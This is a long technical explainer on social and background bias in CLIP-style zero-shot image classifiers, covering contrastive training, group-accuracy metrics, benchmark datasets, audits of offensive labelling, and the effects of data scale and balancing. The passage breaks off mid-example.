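# Bias in zero-shot image classifiers built from text prompts, and how to reduce it

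## How does a text prompt become an image classifier, and when is the classifier biased?

A zero-shot image classifier sorts pictures into classes described only in words. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", and a general-purpose model picks the text that best fits each picture. The user doesn't need to collect labelled examples or train a model for the task. The usual model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on images and texts from the web.

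The model also learns the associations in its training texts. If texts about waterbirds mostly accompany pictures of water, the model will partly identify waterbirds by the water, and it may classify a duck in a forest as a landbird. With people, the associations link occupations or character traits to gender, race or age. Some research tries to remove these associations by changing the prompts, or the vectors the model computes from them, without changing the model itself.

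### Two encoders and one shared space

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of 512 to 1,024 numbers, depending on the version, and the text encoder turns a text into a list of the same length. Such a list is called an embedding and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. OpenAI released CLIP with several image encoders, or backbones. Studies of bias often use ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-L/14 (a larger transformer).

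An image vector and a text vector can be compared only because their encoders were trained together. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. To cover many visual concepts, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. They first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its text.

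One training step takes 32,768 pairs. The encoders produce an embedding for every image and every text, and the program then compares each image with each text, over a billion comparisons in all. The yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions. For arrows of length 1 it equals the dot product. Training adjusts both encoders so that true pairs become more similar and false pairs less so, and this contrast gives the method its name, contrastive training. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $v_i$ for the embedding of its text, both of length 1, and $N$ for the number of pairs. The quantity to minimise is

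$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image $i$ out of all $N$ texts, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for text $i$. The factor $s$ controls how much a small difference in similarity changes these probabilities. Training also sets $s$, up to a maximum of 100.

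Using any visible feature that helps with the matching lowers this loss. If ducks usually appear with ponds, a pond helps match an image to the word "duck", and the formula has no term that distinguishes the pond from the bird.

### From class prompts to a classifier

Classification reuses the matching task with a much shorter pile of texts. Let $f$ be the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder, and $t_1,\dots,t_K$ the class prompts, one for each class. The predicted class of a picture $x$ is

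$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(f(x),\,g(t_k)\big)$$

The $K$ text embeddings, scaled to length 1, form the rows of a matrix. Multiplying this matrix by the image embedding gives one score per class, so the result is an ordinary linear classifier. The weights of such a classifier are usually fitted to labelled data, but here the text encoder outputs them without using any labelled pictures. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object, Radford and colleagues' best model got 76.2% right, matching the original ResNet-50, which had trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

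In older usage, "zero-shot" meant recognising kinds of object that were absent from a model's training data. Here it means that CLIP has not been trained on the dataset at hand, although its 400 million training pairs almost certainly include ducks.

The wording of the prompts also affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous, and captions are rarely a single word. For example, "boxer" is a dog breed in one dataset but could also mean an athlete. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of bare names raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

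An example with invented vectors shows how the rule works and how it goes wrong. Suppose embeddings had just three coordinates, which measure how much the picture or text has to do with a waterbird's body, a landbird's body, and water scenery. Let the waterbird prompt have the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), where the third coordinate is large because of those captions, and let the landbird prompt have the embedding (0, 1, 0). All the vectors have length 1, so each score is just the dot product.

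| Picture | Score for "waterbird" | Score for "landbird" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull over the sea (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0 | waterbird |
| Woodpecker in front of a lake (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.60 | waterbird |

The woodpecker has none of a waterbird's body features, but the lake alone gives its image a score of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the waterbird prompt. With $s$ = 100, the lead of 0.04 becomes a probability of 98%, so the classifier gives the wrong answer with high confidence. Setting the third coordinate of the waterbird prompt to zero would fix this case without changing the image encoder. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar correction for real embeddings, where the unwanted direction does not line up with a single coordinate.

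### Social bias and background bias

The woodpecker's lake is an example of spurious correlation, where a feature often appears with a class in the data but isn't part of what defines the class. Such a feature can be informative, since water does make a waterbird more likely, but relying on it can cause errors on pictures that break the pattern. Social bias means that a system treats people unequally by gender, race or age, for instance by recognising doctors less often when they are women.

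Background bias and gender bias are very different moral problems, but they are nearly the same formally. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give every picture a class $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, and treat each combination as a group. The math is the same whether $a$ is a background or a gender, and the goal in both cases is a classifier whose accuracy does not depend on $a$. Prompts can follow the same scheme. A class prompt names $y$ ("a photo of a waterbird"), a bias prompt names only $a$ ("a photo with a water background"), and a group prompt names both ("a photo of a waterbird on land").

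To use the framework, someone has to know in advance which attribute to worry about and divide it into a few values. That is easy for forests and lakes, but the division is cruder for people. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that gender and race do not reduce to discrete categories; they use binary gender because the existing datasets do.

### Measuring accuracy by group

Take two classes and two attribute values, which makes four groups, and let $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ be the share of pictures in group $g$ that the classifier gets right. Then

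$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g,\qquad \text{gap}=\text{average accuracy}-\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g$$

Some papers write the gap as worst-group error minus average error, which comes to the same number. Here is an invented classifier with a respectable average:

| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 686 | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 35 | 70% |
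| Waterbird on land | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 931 | 93.1% |

The average accuracy is 93.1% and the worst-group accuracy is 40%, a gap of 53.1 points. The classifier does worse than a coin toss on waterbirds on land, but this lowers the average only slightly because the group is 5% of the data. Real classifiers can also have large gaps. A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on bird pictures with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

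Worst-group accuracy is useful because a user's own pictures may mix the four groups in any proportions. Accuracy on any such mixture is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them, provided that the pictures within each group resemble those in the test.

The equal-opportunity gap is a narrower measure. It compares groups that share a class, and takes the difference in how often the classifier recognises them:

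$$\big|\,P(\hat y=y\mid y,\ a=1)-P(\hat y=y\mid y,\ a=2)\,\big|$$

For waterbirds in the table, the equal-opportunity gap is 95 − 40 = 55 points. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) states the ideal behind this measure for face classifiers, which is that each class should be recognised at the same rate in every demographic group. A classifier can meet this ideal by being equally bad for every group. If it recognised 40% of waterbirds on each background, the gap would be zero but the worst-group accuracy would still be at most 40%, so it makes sense to read the two measures together.

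### Measuring skew in search results

Image-text models also rank pictures for a search query, and there a social bias can exist without any wrong answer. No face is the correct result for "a photo of a smart person". What one can count is who turns up. Chuang and colleagues use a measure called MaxSkew, which comes from work on fairness in LinkedIn's talent search. Let $r_{a,k}$ be the share of the top $k$ results that have attribute value $a$, and let $|A|$ be the number of possible values. Then

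$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_{a}\ \log\frac{r_{a,k}}{1/|A|}$$

Suppose the top 100 results show 70 men and 30 women, and the expected share of each is one half. The skew is log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for men and log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for women, and MaxSkew is the larger value, 0.34. A perfectly even result scores 0. The maximum rises with the number of groups, from log 2 = 0.69 for two genders to log 7 = 1.95 for seven race groups, so gender and race scores are not on the same scale. MaxSkew also measures only over-representation. If one of seven groups vanished from the results and the other six shared its places equally, MaxSkew would be only 0.15.

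The pictures for such searches often come from FairFace, a set of 108,501 face images that Kärkkäinen and Joo collected, mostly from Flickr, to balance seven race groups. Crowd workers labelled the race, gender and age group of each face by appearance.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two datasets are the most common in tests of classification. The group sizes below are from *SAGE* (2026), a paper on generating extra training pictures for rare groups, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the same counts.

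| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA: not blond, female | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA: not blond, male | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA: blond, female | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
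| CelebA: blond, male | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs from an existing collection of 200 species and pasting them onto backgrounds from a collection of scenes. Water backgrounds show an ocean or lake, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training split, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. In the validation and test splits, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds, because otherwise the rare combinations of bird and background would have too few images to measure.

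Because of this balancing, the average depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the skewed training split. For the invented classifier above, that method gives an average of 95.6%, whereas counting correct answers on the test split gives 80.3%. The worst group's accuracy is 40% either way, so the gap between it and the average is about 56 points with the first method and about 40 with the second. Averages and gaps from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same weights.

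CelebA consists of about 200,000 real photographs of some ten thousand celebrities. For *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) had a professional labelling company mark forty attributes in each, from eyeglasses to pointy noses. Sagawa and colleagues turned this into a test of spurious correlation, with blond hair as the class and gender as the attribute. In the training split, 94% of the blond people are women, but women and men are almost equally common among people who are not blond. Being male is therefore strong evidence against blond hair (98% of the men are not blond), while being female is only weak evidence either way.

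*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) documents errors in CelebA's labels and shows that a model trained on cleaned labels is more accurate. The prompts can also fail to match the labels. Many papers call the two hair classes "blond" and "dark", and *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the class prompt "a photo of a celebrity with dark hair". But the actual label is "not blond", which also includes grey hair and bald heads. Some apparent classifier errors may therefore just come from a prompt that describes the wrong class. The rarest group, blond men, has only 180 photographs in the test split, so a single photograph changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

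Sagawa and colleagues set up both tests for classifiers that learn from skewed training splits. They created the skew in Waterbirds deliberately, while the CelebA photographs were already skewed. A classifier built from prompts alone doesn't use those splits, so *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), which tests CLIP and the newer image-text model SigLIP 2, lists the same zero-shot results for a 95% and a 100% version of Waterbirds. Some correction methods do use the training pictures. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, for example, take 56 reference images per group, including every waterbird on land in the training split. But if a plain zero-shot classifier relies on the water behind a gull, that association must already have been in the model, because the classifier learned nothing from Waterbirds.

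## Which social biases do these classifiers show, and how much comes from the training data?

In 2021, the year it released CLIP, OpenAI tested the ViT-L/14 version for such associations on 10,000 portraits from FairFace (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, *Evaluating CLIP*). The model had 21 labels to choose from. Fourteen combined FairFace's seven race categories with the two genders. The other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". Every portrait matched one of the race and gender labels, so an ideal classifier would never have picked an offensive one.

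| FairFace category | Crime-related label (%) | Non-human label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The model gave a non-human label to 4.9% of all portraits but to 14.4% of those in the Black category, nearly twice the rate of the next group. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. By race, it gave them most often to White and Indian faces, which doesn't match the expected stereotype. One possible reason is that web captions rarely mention that a person is White. The harmless label would then score lower for those faces, making it easier for an offensive label to get the highest score and be chosen.

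The error rate for young people depends partly on the list of labels. Agarwal and colleagues found that 29.5% of faces aged 10 to 19 got a crime-related or non-human label. When they added the class "child" and reran the same model, the figure fell to 14.7%. With the original list, the model had to put a teenager's face in an adult category or an offensive one, and many faces apparently fitted neither very well. So about half of this error came from the choice of classes.

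The same team tested CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress, with 300 occupations as labels. With a probability threshold of 4%, the top labels for both genders were words like "lawmaker" and "legislator". Lowering the threshold to 0.5% revealed differences that checking only the top label would have missed: "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

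The non-human labels have largely disappeared in some later models. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for choosing training data, repeated OpenAI's test on its own best models and found that no subgroup got non-human labels more than 0.1% of the time. However, the *DataComp* models trained on images with blurred faces still misclassified 20.7% of the Black men and 19.3% of the East Asian men in FairFace as women.

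### Neckties, professions and hair colour

In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) studied how well models recognise objects in photographs that also show a person, a more ordinary use than labelling portraits "criminal". They took 25,215 images from Visual Genome, a collection in which annotators have marked the objects, and kept the 408 kinds of object that appear in at least 50 images with each gender. For each object, they computed average precision separately for images of men and images of women. Average precision is high when the model ranks images that contain the object above images that don't.

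CLIP (ViT-B/32) recognised many objects better when they appeared with one gender, such as neckties on men. An object detector and a segmentation model that both build on CLIP often had gaps in the same direction. Averaging over all objects hid most of this, because gaps in favour of men and gaps in favour of women cancel out. A longer preprint of the study, *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023), added a second collection of photographs, COCO. For 20 objects, CLIP's gap was larger than five points and favoured the same gender in both collections.

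Many of the gaps also matched the gender associations in word2vec, an older set of word vectors trained only on news text. Hall and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the bias comes from language. But they also found other causes. Annotators had labeled some women's halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, as "neckties". Women's hair tends to be longer and takes up more of the picture, so it's easier to detect. A gap in accuracy between men and women can therefore come from the test images as well as from the model.

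Most of the more recent audits test the older encoders again. In *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 15 loaded or neutral words, one at a time, to the labels of ordinary face and profession datasets and counted how often a model picked the added word instead of the correct label. ALIGN, a Google model of the same type and age as CLIP, picked "genius" much more often for men than for women. The paper's charts rescale each model's values separately, so they can't be used to rank the models.

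*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on photographs of people in 42 professions. It measured a gender bias of 0.381 using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (two things are unrelated) to 1 (one fully determines the other). The study then searched the image encoder for attention heads (small components that each combine information from different parts of the picture) that carry gender information. Switching off the four heads most strongly linked to gender reduced the bias by 5%, to 0.362, and slightly raised accuracy. Most of the bias must therefore come from elsewhere in the network or be spread thinly across it. Switching off heads had a weaker and less consistent effect on age bias.

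*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the broadest audit that includes newer encoders. It tested 194 public encoders, including 15 versions of SigLIP 2, on the CelebA hair-colour task. Its prompts for "not blond" cover grey hair and baldness as well as dark hair, which avoids the mismatch between prompt and label that affects many other papers. Encoders trained on DFN-5B, a heavily filtered web collection, had the highest average worst-group accuracy, 86.2%, so even they misclassified about one in seven pictures in their worst group, which is usually blond men.

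### Why co-occurrence becomes similarity

If these biases come from the training texts, there should be a mechanism that turns word counts into angles between vectors. The contrastive loss supplies one. Consider its first fraction, the probability of picking the right text for an image $x$ out of all $N$. Let $p(x,t)$ be how often image $x$ and text $t$ occur as a pair, and let $p(x)$ and $p(t)$ be how often each occurs at all. Someone who knew these frequencies could apply Bayes' rule, and the best possible guess that $t_i$ is the partner of $x$ would be

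$$\frac{r(x,t_i)}{\sum_j r(x,t_j)},\qquad r(x,t)=\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

The ratio $r$ compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance. The loss is lowest when the model's own probabilities equal these ideal ones. The model's formula has the same shape, with $e^{s\,u\cdot v}$ in the place of $r$, so the two agree when

$$s\,u\cdot v=\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}+c$$

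The first fraction alone would let $c$ vary by image, because any term that depends only on the image cancels out. The second fraction, which is used to pick an image for a text, would likewise let $c$ vary by text. Satisfying both requires the same $c$ for every pair. Training therefore pushes the similarity of an image and a text towards the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would do so by chance.

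To see what this does to a stereotype, take the word "nurse" and ignore everything in a picture except the gender of the person. Suppose 90% of the pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, while women are 45% of all people pictured. The two log ratios are

$$\log\frac{0.90}{0.45}=0.69\ \text{(women)},\qquad \log\frac{0.10}{0.55}=-1.70\ \text{(men)}$$

The difference is 2.40, which with $s$ = 100 is only 0.024 in cosine similarity. But given the text "nurse" and two pictures, one of a woman and one of a man, the model would assign a probability of 92% to the picture of the woman.

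The formula divides by how common each group is overall. If women were 45% of the people in nurse pictures, as they are in the whole collection, both log ratios would be zero, even though men outnumber women. The association comes from the difference between the mix in one kind of caption and the mix in the whole collection. Real-world shares don't enter the formula, so a collection in which 90% of pictured nurses are women has the same effect whether women make up 90% or 60% of actual nurses.

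This describes an ideal model with unlimited data and no limit on what its vectors can express. A real encoder has to represent every image and text in the same few hundred dimensions, so it can only approximate the ratios, and one has to measure how closely it does so.

### Who is in the training pictures

OpenAI has not released CLIP's 400 million training pairs, but LAION-400M, a dataset of about the same size, is public. The nonprofit LAION compiled it from a web crawl, and the OpenCLIP project has trained models with CLIP's design on it. Researchers can therefore compare the dataset directly with models that learned from it.

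Using CLIP to select the image-caption pairs may also have carried over its biases. LAION used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its caption and kept only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.3. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), Birhane and colleagues showed that CLIP tends to prefer captions that fit gender stereotypes, for example, for pictures of female astronauts. A filter with that preference could drop some accurate captions because they are unusual. In 2021, the same researchers also documented misogynistic and racist material in LAION-400M.

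Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, set out to count the people in the whole dataset. They had 376 million of its image-text pairs, because some image links had gone dead. They used an object detector to draw a box around every person it found, then discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, where gender is no longer recognisable. This left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

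Because 200 million boxes were too many to label by hand, Girrbach and colleagues had three multimodal language models label a sample of three million as female, male, mixed or unclear. They then trained a small, fast classifier on the boxes where the models agreed (for the rare "mixed" boxes, two votes out of three could be enough). It reached 97.2% accuracy on held-out boxes of the same kind. They built a second classifier for seven categories of race or ethnicity in a similar way, but its labels are much less reliable. When two people labelled the same 648 images, their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was only 0.654, and the classifier's agreement with them was 0.638. The classifier is therefore about as good as a human annotator, which is a low standard for this task.

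About 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Without the mixed and unclear boxes, women make up 45%, the figure in the nurse example. Race is unclear in more than half of the boxes. White people account for 28%, about four times as many as Black people, the next largest group.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, found a similar tilt in the larger successor dataset. They ran two standard classifiers on the 79,902 faces in a random sample. One estimated the share of men at 57 to 61%, the other at over 70%. Both estimated the White share at 50 to 60%. The sampling error is about half a percentage point, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the classifiers. Angry faces were disproportionately male and happy ones disproportionately female, but the program that classified the expressions is right only about two-thirds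 of the time on its own benchmark and may itself reflect stereotypes.

Girrbach and colleagues then looked at captions containing any of 63 crime-related words. The table compares each group's share of the people pictured with those captions to its share in the whole dataset.

| Group | Change in share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
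| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These percentages are changes relative to each group's normal share, so Middle Eastern people appear with crime words about three times as often as expected from their overall share. The captions may not accuse them of anything, because a caption describes the whole picture and the person in it may be a victim, a lawyer or an actor. The word list includes "prosecution" and "warrant", and also "battery", which in web captions can mean the electrical kind. This hardly matters for a contrastive model, because its loss depends only on the picture and the word occurring together.

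The table also fits OpenAI's 2021 results badly. OpenAI's model gave crime-related labels to White faces most often, while in LAION-400M White people appear with crime words less than expected. OpenAI used different training data and an unusual set of labels, so this doesn't refute the co-occurrence account, but it's a reason not to infer a model's behaviour directly from a dataset's captions.

### How well the counts predict the model's bias

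The most direct test of the account is a regression that Girrbach and colleagues ran on thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word $c$ they took all captions that contain it and whose pictures show only women or only men, and computed the share with women. This is the bias in the data. For the bias in the model, they measured how much closer the word's embedding lies to pictures of women, $F$, than to pictures of men, $M$:

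$$d(c)=\frac{m_F(c)-m_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $m_F(c)$ and $m_M(c)$ are the word's average cosine similarity to the two sets of pictures, and $\sigma(c)$ is the standard deviation of its similarity across all pictures in both sets. Dividing by $\sigma(c)$ puts all words on the same scale. They then fitted a straight line to predict $d(c)$ from the share of women. $R^2$ measures how well the line fits, as the fraction of the variation in model bias between words that the line accounts for.

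For an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M, $R^2$ ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the pictures of men and women used to measure it. It was highest with pictures from LAION-400M and lower with pictures from two outside collections. The same trends held across 12 CLIP models. Two image generators whose training data came from the larger LAION collection had $R^2$ values of 0.63 and 0.64.

This is strong evidence because it covers 2,261 words and the predictor is very crude. The share of women beside a word ignores everything else about the caption and the picture, yet it predicts most of the differences between words. According to the log-ratio formula, the model's bias should depend on the logarithm of the odds of seeing a woman, which gives a sideways S-curve instead of a line. The curve and the line are nearly the same for mixed professions and diverge for very lopsided ones. When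 Girrbach and colleagues allowed curves, $R^2$ rose by one to three points, which fits the formula.

That leaves 29 to 43% of the variation unexplained. Some of it must be noise, since the gender labels contain errors and a word can have several meanings. Another part probably comes from indirect association. If "pilot" often occurs with cockpits, and machinery elsewhere in the data occurs with men, the model can associate "pilot" with men even if half of the pictured pilots are women. Counting only direct co-occurrences misses this. The order of the training examples and the settings of the training algorithm may also contribute, but separating their effect requires training new models.

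A high $R^2$ also doesn't show whether models amplify the bias in their training data. It measures whether the words with the most lopsided pictures also have the most lopsided embeddings, so a model that doubled every bias in its data would get the same $R^2$ as one that copied each bias exactly. The paper's claim that "60 to 70% of the bias is predictable from the data" therefore describes differences between words.

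The fit also depends on the word list. It was weaker on So-B-It, a list designed to cover ten types of social bias, which Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that this is because So-B-It has more general words, including many adjectives, which often appear in captions that aren't about people. This is a problem because many bias tests use such adjectives. The regression for race was inconclusive because most words occur too rarely with pictures of people who aren't White to give reliable shares. A link between data and model is therefore plausible for race, but nobody has measured it well.

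### Does more data help?

The log-ratio formula suggests that more training data shouldn't help much with stereotypes. Adding image-caption pairs with the same mix of people and captions lets the model estimate the ratios better but doesn't change them. In practice, a larger collection never has quite the same mix, so the effect has to be measured, and the results so far have not given a clear answer.

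*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenCLIP models of the same design trained on either 400 million or 2 billion LAION image-text pairs. The models classified 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, using OpenAI's seven offensive labels plus "human being". Everyone in the portraits wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral expression. The table shows the share of men's portraits that each model labelled "criminal".

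| Encoder | Black men, 400M | Black men, 2B | White men, 400M | White men, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.0% | 49.5% | 62.6% | 26.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | 99.5% | 79.6% | 89.3% | 33.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 12.4% | 77.4% | 8.1% | 61.3% |

The paper's best-known finding, in the last row, is that with more data the largest model became far more likely to label Black men criminals, a rise of 65 percentage points. (The abstract writes "65%", which understates the change, since the rate became six times as high.) In the two smaller models the rate fell. A breakdown over all eight labels shows that, for Black men in the largest model, "suspicious person" fell by 65 points as "criminal" rose, while the share labelled "human being" barely moved, so the model mostly replaced one insulting label with another. The harm to women was clearer. The share of White women whom the largest model labelled "human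 being" fell by 56 points, and the share of Latina women by 41.

An earlier paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), reports that OpenAI's CLIP gave nearly 87% of these portraits an offensive label. In OpenAI's FairFace test, every race category got crime-related labels less than a quarter of the time. Both tests used the same offensive labels. The main difference was in the harmless ones, since OpenAI offered fourteen descriptions of race and gender and the later test offered only "human being", an unusual caption for a portrait. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of labels, or a synonym for "human being", could reverse their results. The comparison does establish that the larger dataset brought no general improvement.

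Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, varied the size of the encoder, the amount of data and its source. They compared how often the model chose crime-related labels for men and for women. Their score, "Max Skew", is the relative gap between two groups, so a model that labels 3% of men and 1% of women as criminals scores 2. Despite the similar name, it is different from the measure for search results described earlier. PATA, the second test set, shows people in scenes such as offices and laboratories.

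| Encoder | Training data | FairFace | PATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400M | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400M | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400M | 0.45 | 1.86 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2B | 1.07 | 1.98 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400M | 2.18 | 3.10 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2B | 2.65 | 1.24 |

More LAION data made the gender gap larger in three of four comparisons and much smaller in the fourth. Larger encoders had smaller gaps when trained on OpenAI's data, but usually larger ones when trained on LAION's. According to the abstract, replacing OpenAI's data with LAION's improves gender fairness, but at 400 million pairs it did so in only one of four comparisons, and it made the gap for ViT-L/14 roughly ten times larger or more. The general conclusion that the source of the data matters a lot seems right, but the direction of the effect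 is much less certain. A relative gap can also mislead when the label is rare. On FairFace, OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 gave crime-related labels to 3% of faces, while CLIP ViT-L/14, despite its small gap, gave them to 13%.

On accuracy tests, encoders trained on more data tend to do better. Sarridis and colleagues ranked their 194 encoders by the amount of training data and by worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and found a correlation of 0.57 between the rankings (1 would mean identical order). The correlation for the number of parameters was 0.48, but this seems to come from other differences between large and small models. In 26 comparisons of encoders that differed only in size, the larger one did worse on the worst group 16 times, although it did better on ImageNet 25 times. Models trained on filtered data also did better. On a harder test with cars in misleading surroundings, those trained on a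 filtered collection of about 2 billion pairs averaged 78.7% in the worst group, against 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two sets of models also differ in design, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

These results are compatible with the more pessimistic ones. A model that has seen more blond men will recognise them more reliably, because blond hair is visible. Criminality isn't visible in a portrait, so a model can only learn which people's pictures appear with the word. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) studied the snap judgements that people make from faces, such as whether someone looks trustworthy. The larger a CLIP model's training set, the more closely the structure of its biases resembled the structure of human biases. This would be expected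 if extra data mainly improves the model's estimate of what people write.

### Does balanced data help?

If the ratios cause the bias, changing them should reduce it. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind by training over 150 models, most of them on a billion image-text pairs each. Because they changed only the data in training, their results are better evidence about cause and effect than a regression would be.

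They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias means that one group is more common overall, or that the model favours one group when a picture gives no hint of gender. Association bias means that an occupation is linked with one gender more than the other. Their algorithm infers perceived gender and occupation from the pictures and texts, then discards about 10% of the pairs so that men and women are equally common and gender no longer correlates with any listed occupation. A second version also removes correlations between gender and a list of related things, such as computers and briefcases, to keep the model from linking "pilot" with men indirectly through them.

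Balancing reduced both kinds of bias. The extra list helped against representation bias but left more association bias than plain balancing did, probably because the algorithm can't meet so many constraints at once. In models trained on the original data, association bias increased with longer training, which again suggests that models copy the associations more closely as they train on more pairs.

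The team also trained two larger SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each, one with balancing and one without. They gave each model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and had it choose which one showed, for example, a nurse. The score is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the most lopsided occupation. On FairFace, balancing lowered the score from 38.8 to 29.9, which means the model picked the favoured gender 65% of the time instead of 69%. On two other collections of pictures, the score fell from 38.2 to 33.7 and from 28.4 to 20.5. ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 77.0% to 77.5%.

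That is a modest gain for changing the whole training set. The labels for gender and occupation are imperfect, and the listed correlations are only some of those in the data, so part of the association remains after balancing. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is worthwhile but has to be combined with other corrections. Balancing doesn't seem to work by removing the model's ability to recognize gender, since the balanced models in their main experiments could still tell men from women about as well as the others.

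They also trained a model on the original data for the first 90% of training and on balanced data for the last 10%. Representation bias dropped quickly, because it depends mostly on the most recent training data. Association bias changed only gradually, in line with the total time spent on balanced data. A short round of extra training on balanced pictures will therefore probably leave a finished encoder still associating "nurse" more closely with women than with men.

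## Why does an inherited association make the classifier fail on some groups?

The classifier starts to fail when the bird suggests one class and the background the other, as with the woodpecker in front of a lake.

In *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) explain the error with a small invented example. (Their own method, RoboShot, asks a language model which biases to remove.) Each embedding has two coordinates. The first describes the bird and is positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds. The second describes the background and is positive for water and negative for land. The waterbird prompt is (0.6, 0.4) and the landbird prompt is its opposite, (−0.6, −0.4). A picture of a landbird on water is (−0.3, 0.7), so its score for "waterbird" is

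$$0.6\times(-0.3)+0.4\times 0.7=-0.18+0.28=0.10$$

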